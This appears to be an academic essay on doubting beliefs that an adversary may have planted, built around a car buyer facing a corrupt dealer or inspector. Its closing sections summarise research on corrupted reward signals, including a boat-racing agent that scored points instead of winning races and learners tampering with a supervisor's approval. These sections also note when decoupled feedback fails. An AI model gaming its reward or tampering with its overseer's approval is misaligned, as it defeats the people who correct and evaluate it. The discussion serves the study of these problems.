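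An adversary also makes the record less relevant. A buyer's success in honest deals is a poor guide to a deal that a dealer has designed to fool them. The dealer can even improve the buyer's record on purpose, by selling them several good cars before an expensive lemon. Roush asks people to use everything relevant they know about how they formed a belief, which would include a known risk of being tricked this way. But the buyer would then need to estimate how likely the trick is, and they can't get that estimate from a record of past purchases.

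### Doubt about beliefs formed arbitrarily

A belief can have causes that are unrelated to its truth even if nobody planted it. For example, most people hold religious and political views much like those of their parents and friends. Schoenfield (2023), in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, says that someone regards a belief as arbitrarily formed if they think they would have been just as likely to form it had it been false. In one of her examples, a coin toss decides whether a wall is red or blue, and a separate toss decides which colour it appears to be.

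A person who goes by the wall's appearance has an even chance of being right, so it isn't obvious why someone who cares about truth should object to doing so. Schoenfield's answer depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 that the wall is red then has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the colour. Moving to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the appearance, has a penalty of 0.04 half the time and 0.64 the other half, or 0.34 on average. If we used the distance itself instead of its square, both methods would have an average penalty of 0.5. Schoenfield argues that we value accuracy in ways more like the squared measure, on which people expect their own credence to be more accurate than any other. One of her reasons is that we don't know what choices we will face. If we want our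 future selves to choose well, and expect no new evidence, we should want them to have the credences we have now.

The argument works only for someone who has a definite credence to fall back on. People who have no opinion may not be exactly 50% confident, because a tiny piece of evidence would not tip them either way. Schoenfield represents their state by a range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and finds no accuracy-based reason to prefer the range to a single credence within it.

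What we should do about a doubtful belief therefore depends on what opinion we have left when we set it aside. She imagines proving a logic exercise after an evening of drinking and remembering that only half her answers were right last time. If she sets the proof aside, her credence in the conclusion is 0.5, because half of the exercises in her book have that answer, so she should give up the conclusion until the morning. But when she sets aside her belief that people aren't reincarnated, along with everything else her upbringing taught her on the subject, she has no opinion at all. Accuracy then gives her no reason to give up the belief, as long as her confidence stays within the range.

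That permission doesn't help the car buyer much. If setting the mechanic's advice aside leaves the buyer with a range from 0.5 to 0.8, credences of 0.7 and 0.55 are both permissible on grounds of accuracy, but the buyer should buy only at 0.7. A planted belief may also be worse than arbitrary. Suppose a dealer talks up nine lemons in ten but only three good cars in ten. If good cars and lemons are equally common, a buyer who discovers that their good opinion of a car came from the dealer should lower their credence that it's good to 0.25.

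Schoenfield also argues that aiming at accuracy can't lead a person to doubt. In her example, she and her friend Jane work out their shares of a restaurant bill. Schoenfield gets 48.30 and Jane gets 46.50, and they have been right equally often in past disagreements. Jane says that since the answer is 46.50, this must be one of the times when she is right. If Jane takes her answer for granted, giving it up looks like exchanging a true belief for no belief. In Schoenfield's view, doubt is "something that happens to us" and not a conclusion we reach by aiming at accuracy. If she is right, the regress can trouble only people who have already begun to doubt, and the people a manipulator has deceived most thoroughly may never start doubting.

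### Mistakes about what is rational

The doubt can spread from beliefs about cars to beliefs about how to reason. Suppose the evidence rationally requires a buyer to suspect a dealer, but the dealer pays a brilliant lecturer to convince the buyer that rational people never suspect anyone polite. If good enough lectures can make it rational to hold any view about rationality, the buyer can't use the rules of reasoning to stop the regress.

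In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that they can't. He holds that any mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. He derives this from the principle that a rational person can't both have an attitude and believe that rationality forbids it in their situation. In the buyer's case, the evidence requires suspicion, so a fully rational buyer is suspicious. If that buyer also accepted the lecturer's view, they would be suspicious while believing that rationality forbids their suspicion, which the principle rules out. So a fully rational buyer doesn't accept the lecturer's view, however persuasive the lecture was.

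Brian Weatherson challenges the principle with the example of Frances, who correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious crime, until brilliant Kantian professors persuade her otherwise. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that she should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is also a reason to do as they say. Either their expertise also counts in favour of telling the truth, or whatever makes lying the rational choice also counts against their testimony. In either case, rationality would not both require her to lie and permit her to believe that rationality forbids lying.

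The reply is plausible, but the result gives the buyer limited help. Titelbaum restricts it to truths about rationality that people can know without relying on experience, so it doesn't cover whether the inspector took a bribe. He also offers it as a way to evaluate people's states of mind, not as advice. If the lecturer has convinced the buyer, the buyer is making a mistake, but will use the mistaken view to judge whether that view is correct.

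### Reliability that nobody has verified

William Alston argued in "Level Confusions in Epistemology" (1980) that philosophers often confuse being justified in believing something with being justified in believing that one is justified. A child who sees rain through the window can be justified in believing that it is raining without any opinion about how reliable eyesight is. If the same goes for the car buyer, the mechanic only has to be reliable and honest. The buyer doesn't have to judge whether the mechanic is, so the regress never starts.

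Two buyers could have exactly the same experiences even if one has an honest mechanic and the other has a mechanic paid by the dealer. On this view, the first buyer may be justified and the second not, but neither can tell which one they are. Schoenfield similarly objects that letting people keep a belief if they in fact got things right doesn't help someone who is wondering whether they did.

Facts that a person can't access can still affect how well they choose. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, describe Jane, whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She can't tell which, and thinks each equally likely. She can buy either of two bets for 25 cents each. One pays a dollar if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the other pays a dollar if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she gives the bet on rain a 30% chance of paying and the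 bet on dry weather only 20%, so she buys the bet on rain. But that bet can't pay, because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys the bet on dry weather, which can't pay either, so she loses 25 cents in both cases.

They propose that agents should choose as if they were certain of their actual credences, utilities and available acts. Jane would then buy the other bet in each case, which pays 40% of the time and earns her 15 cents on average. She doesn't have to know her credence, because it already determines what the rule recommends. Someone building a robot that can't fully know its own mind could program it to choose this way, and it would do better than one that relied on its uncertain beliefs about its own mind.

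The obvious objection is that a decision theory should guide people, and Jane wouldn't understand why she was making these choices. She might be horrified to find herself staking her life on a fact about her own credences to win a nickel. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory doesn't meet this standard either, because its recommendations depend on credences that people can't always identify.

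This makes Alston's view more attractive as an account of how an agent can succeed without checking itself. But the method covers only the agent's credences, utilities and options, which a decision rule uses anyway, and not where the credences came from. If a dealer has raised the robot's credence in good cars, the robot will act on the raised credence with complete confidence. Isaacs and Levinstein allow that a builder might make a robot's choices respond to other facts, such as its height, but the builder would need a way to detect planted credences before making the robot's choices respond to them.

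### Rules that make the belief matter less

A buyer could instead stop trying to certify the inspector and adopt a rule such as "buy only if a bank will hold the money until the car has run for six months". If this reduces the loss on a lemon from 6,000 to 500, then with even odds of a lemon, buying is worth 1,750 on average even if the inspector has taken a bribe.

With the rule, the buyer no longer needs to know whether the inspector is honest, but still needs to know whether the bank is. The chance that the bank is working with the dealer and would release the money at once has to be below about 0.64. The dealer might also have suggested the rule. The buyer has therefore replaced a question about the inspector with one about the bank, which is worthwhile if banks are harder to corrupt than inspectors.

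A person who follows a rule out of habit avoids the regress, but if a dealer taught them the habit, they are no safer than someone with a planted belief.

### Learning from a signal that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a form of this problem that is simple enough for proofs. The learner is supposed to earn as much true reward as possible but sees only a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a program learning a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

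Each state s has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. In that state the learner observes

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can leave the reward alone or change it to anything else. They measure regret in true reward, against the best policy for someone who knows both functions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst learner there could be.

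The proof pairs each possible world with one that has the opposite rewards but produces the same observations. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. The signal may be right, or it may be reversed, so that cakes are worth 1 and the shower 0. More experience can't help the robot tell these worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction x of T rounds in the shower, it loses (1 − x)T in reward if the signal is right and xT if it is reversed. The larger of these losses is at least T/2.

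Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a signal that anything could have corrupted has no connection with the truth. They therefore add assumptions that make the problem much easier. The learner can reach any state and stay there, many states have high rewards, and at most a known number q of the risky states are corrupt. Even then, two kinds of Bayesian learner can do almost as badly as possible, including one that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward. With six risky states, two of them corrupt, the state the learner settles on could have a true reward of 1/6 while another has a true reward of 1. The learner would then get 5/6 less than it could have in every round, forever. It may have considered this world unlikely and expected to do well, but nothing it observes will correct it. This makes the rejoinder to the Bayesian reply precise, since a prior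 can cover every level of corruption and still leave the learner permanently wrong.

The problem is that the learner finds out about each state only while it is in that state. If the signal in the shower is falsely high, nothing outside the shower contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets the learner receive information in one state about the reward of another. A supervisor might describe the value of standing in the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, for instance. They prove that the learner can find all the true rewards, and that its average regret per round falls to zero, if it can get feedback about every state in at least one of these ways:

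- from a state that it knows to be safe;
- from more than 2q different states, so that a majority must be right.

Reports from three states are enough if at most one state is corrupt, and five are needed if two may be. Likewise, three inspectors who never make honest mistakes can settle whether a car is good if the dealer has bribed at most one of them. The buyer doesn't need to know which inspector, if any, was bribed, or to have anyone vouch for the others.

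However, the learner has to be told which states are safe or how many may be corrupt, and it could be wrong about either. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives a report. This fits a faulty sensor that the learner can move away from, but not a supervisor with mistaken views, who would give the same false report everywhere. If every source may be corrupt in a consistent way, the impossibility result applies again.

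When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most five of them are corrupt. A learner that picks one of the 100 at random gets a true reward of at least 0.855 on average, whereas the state that looks best might have a true reward of zero. Random choice protects the learner only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

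Later work applied decoupling to actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the learner carry out one action while a supervisor evaluates another, which the learner has drawn separately. If the action carried out interferes with the supervisor's answer, the false approval goes to the action the supervisor was evaluating. On average, interfering therefore brings no special credit to the action that caused it, and the learner has no incentive to repeat it. The method works without a safe state, but it requires that the interference not depend on which action the supervisor is evaluating, so a manipulator who could see the question and falsify the answer to suit it would defeat the method.
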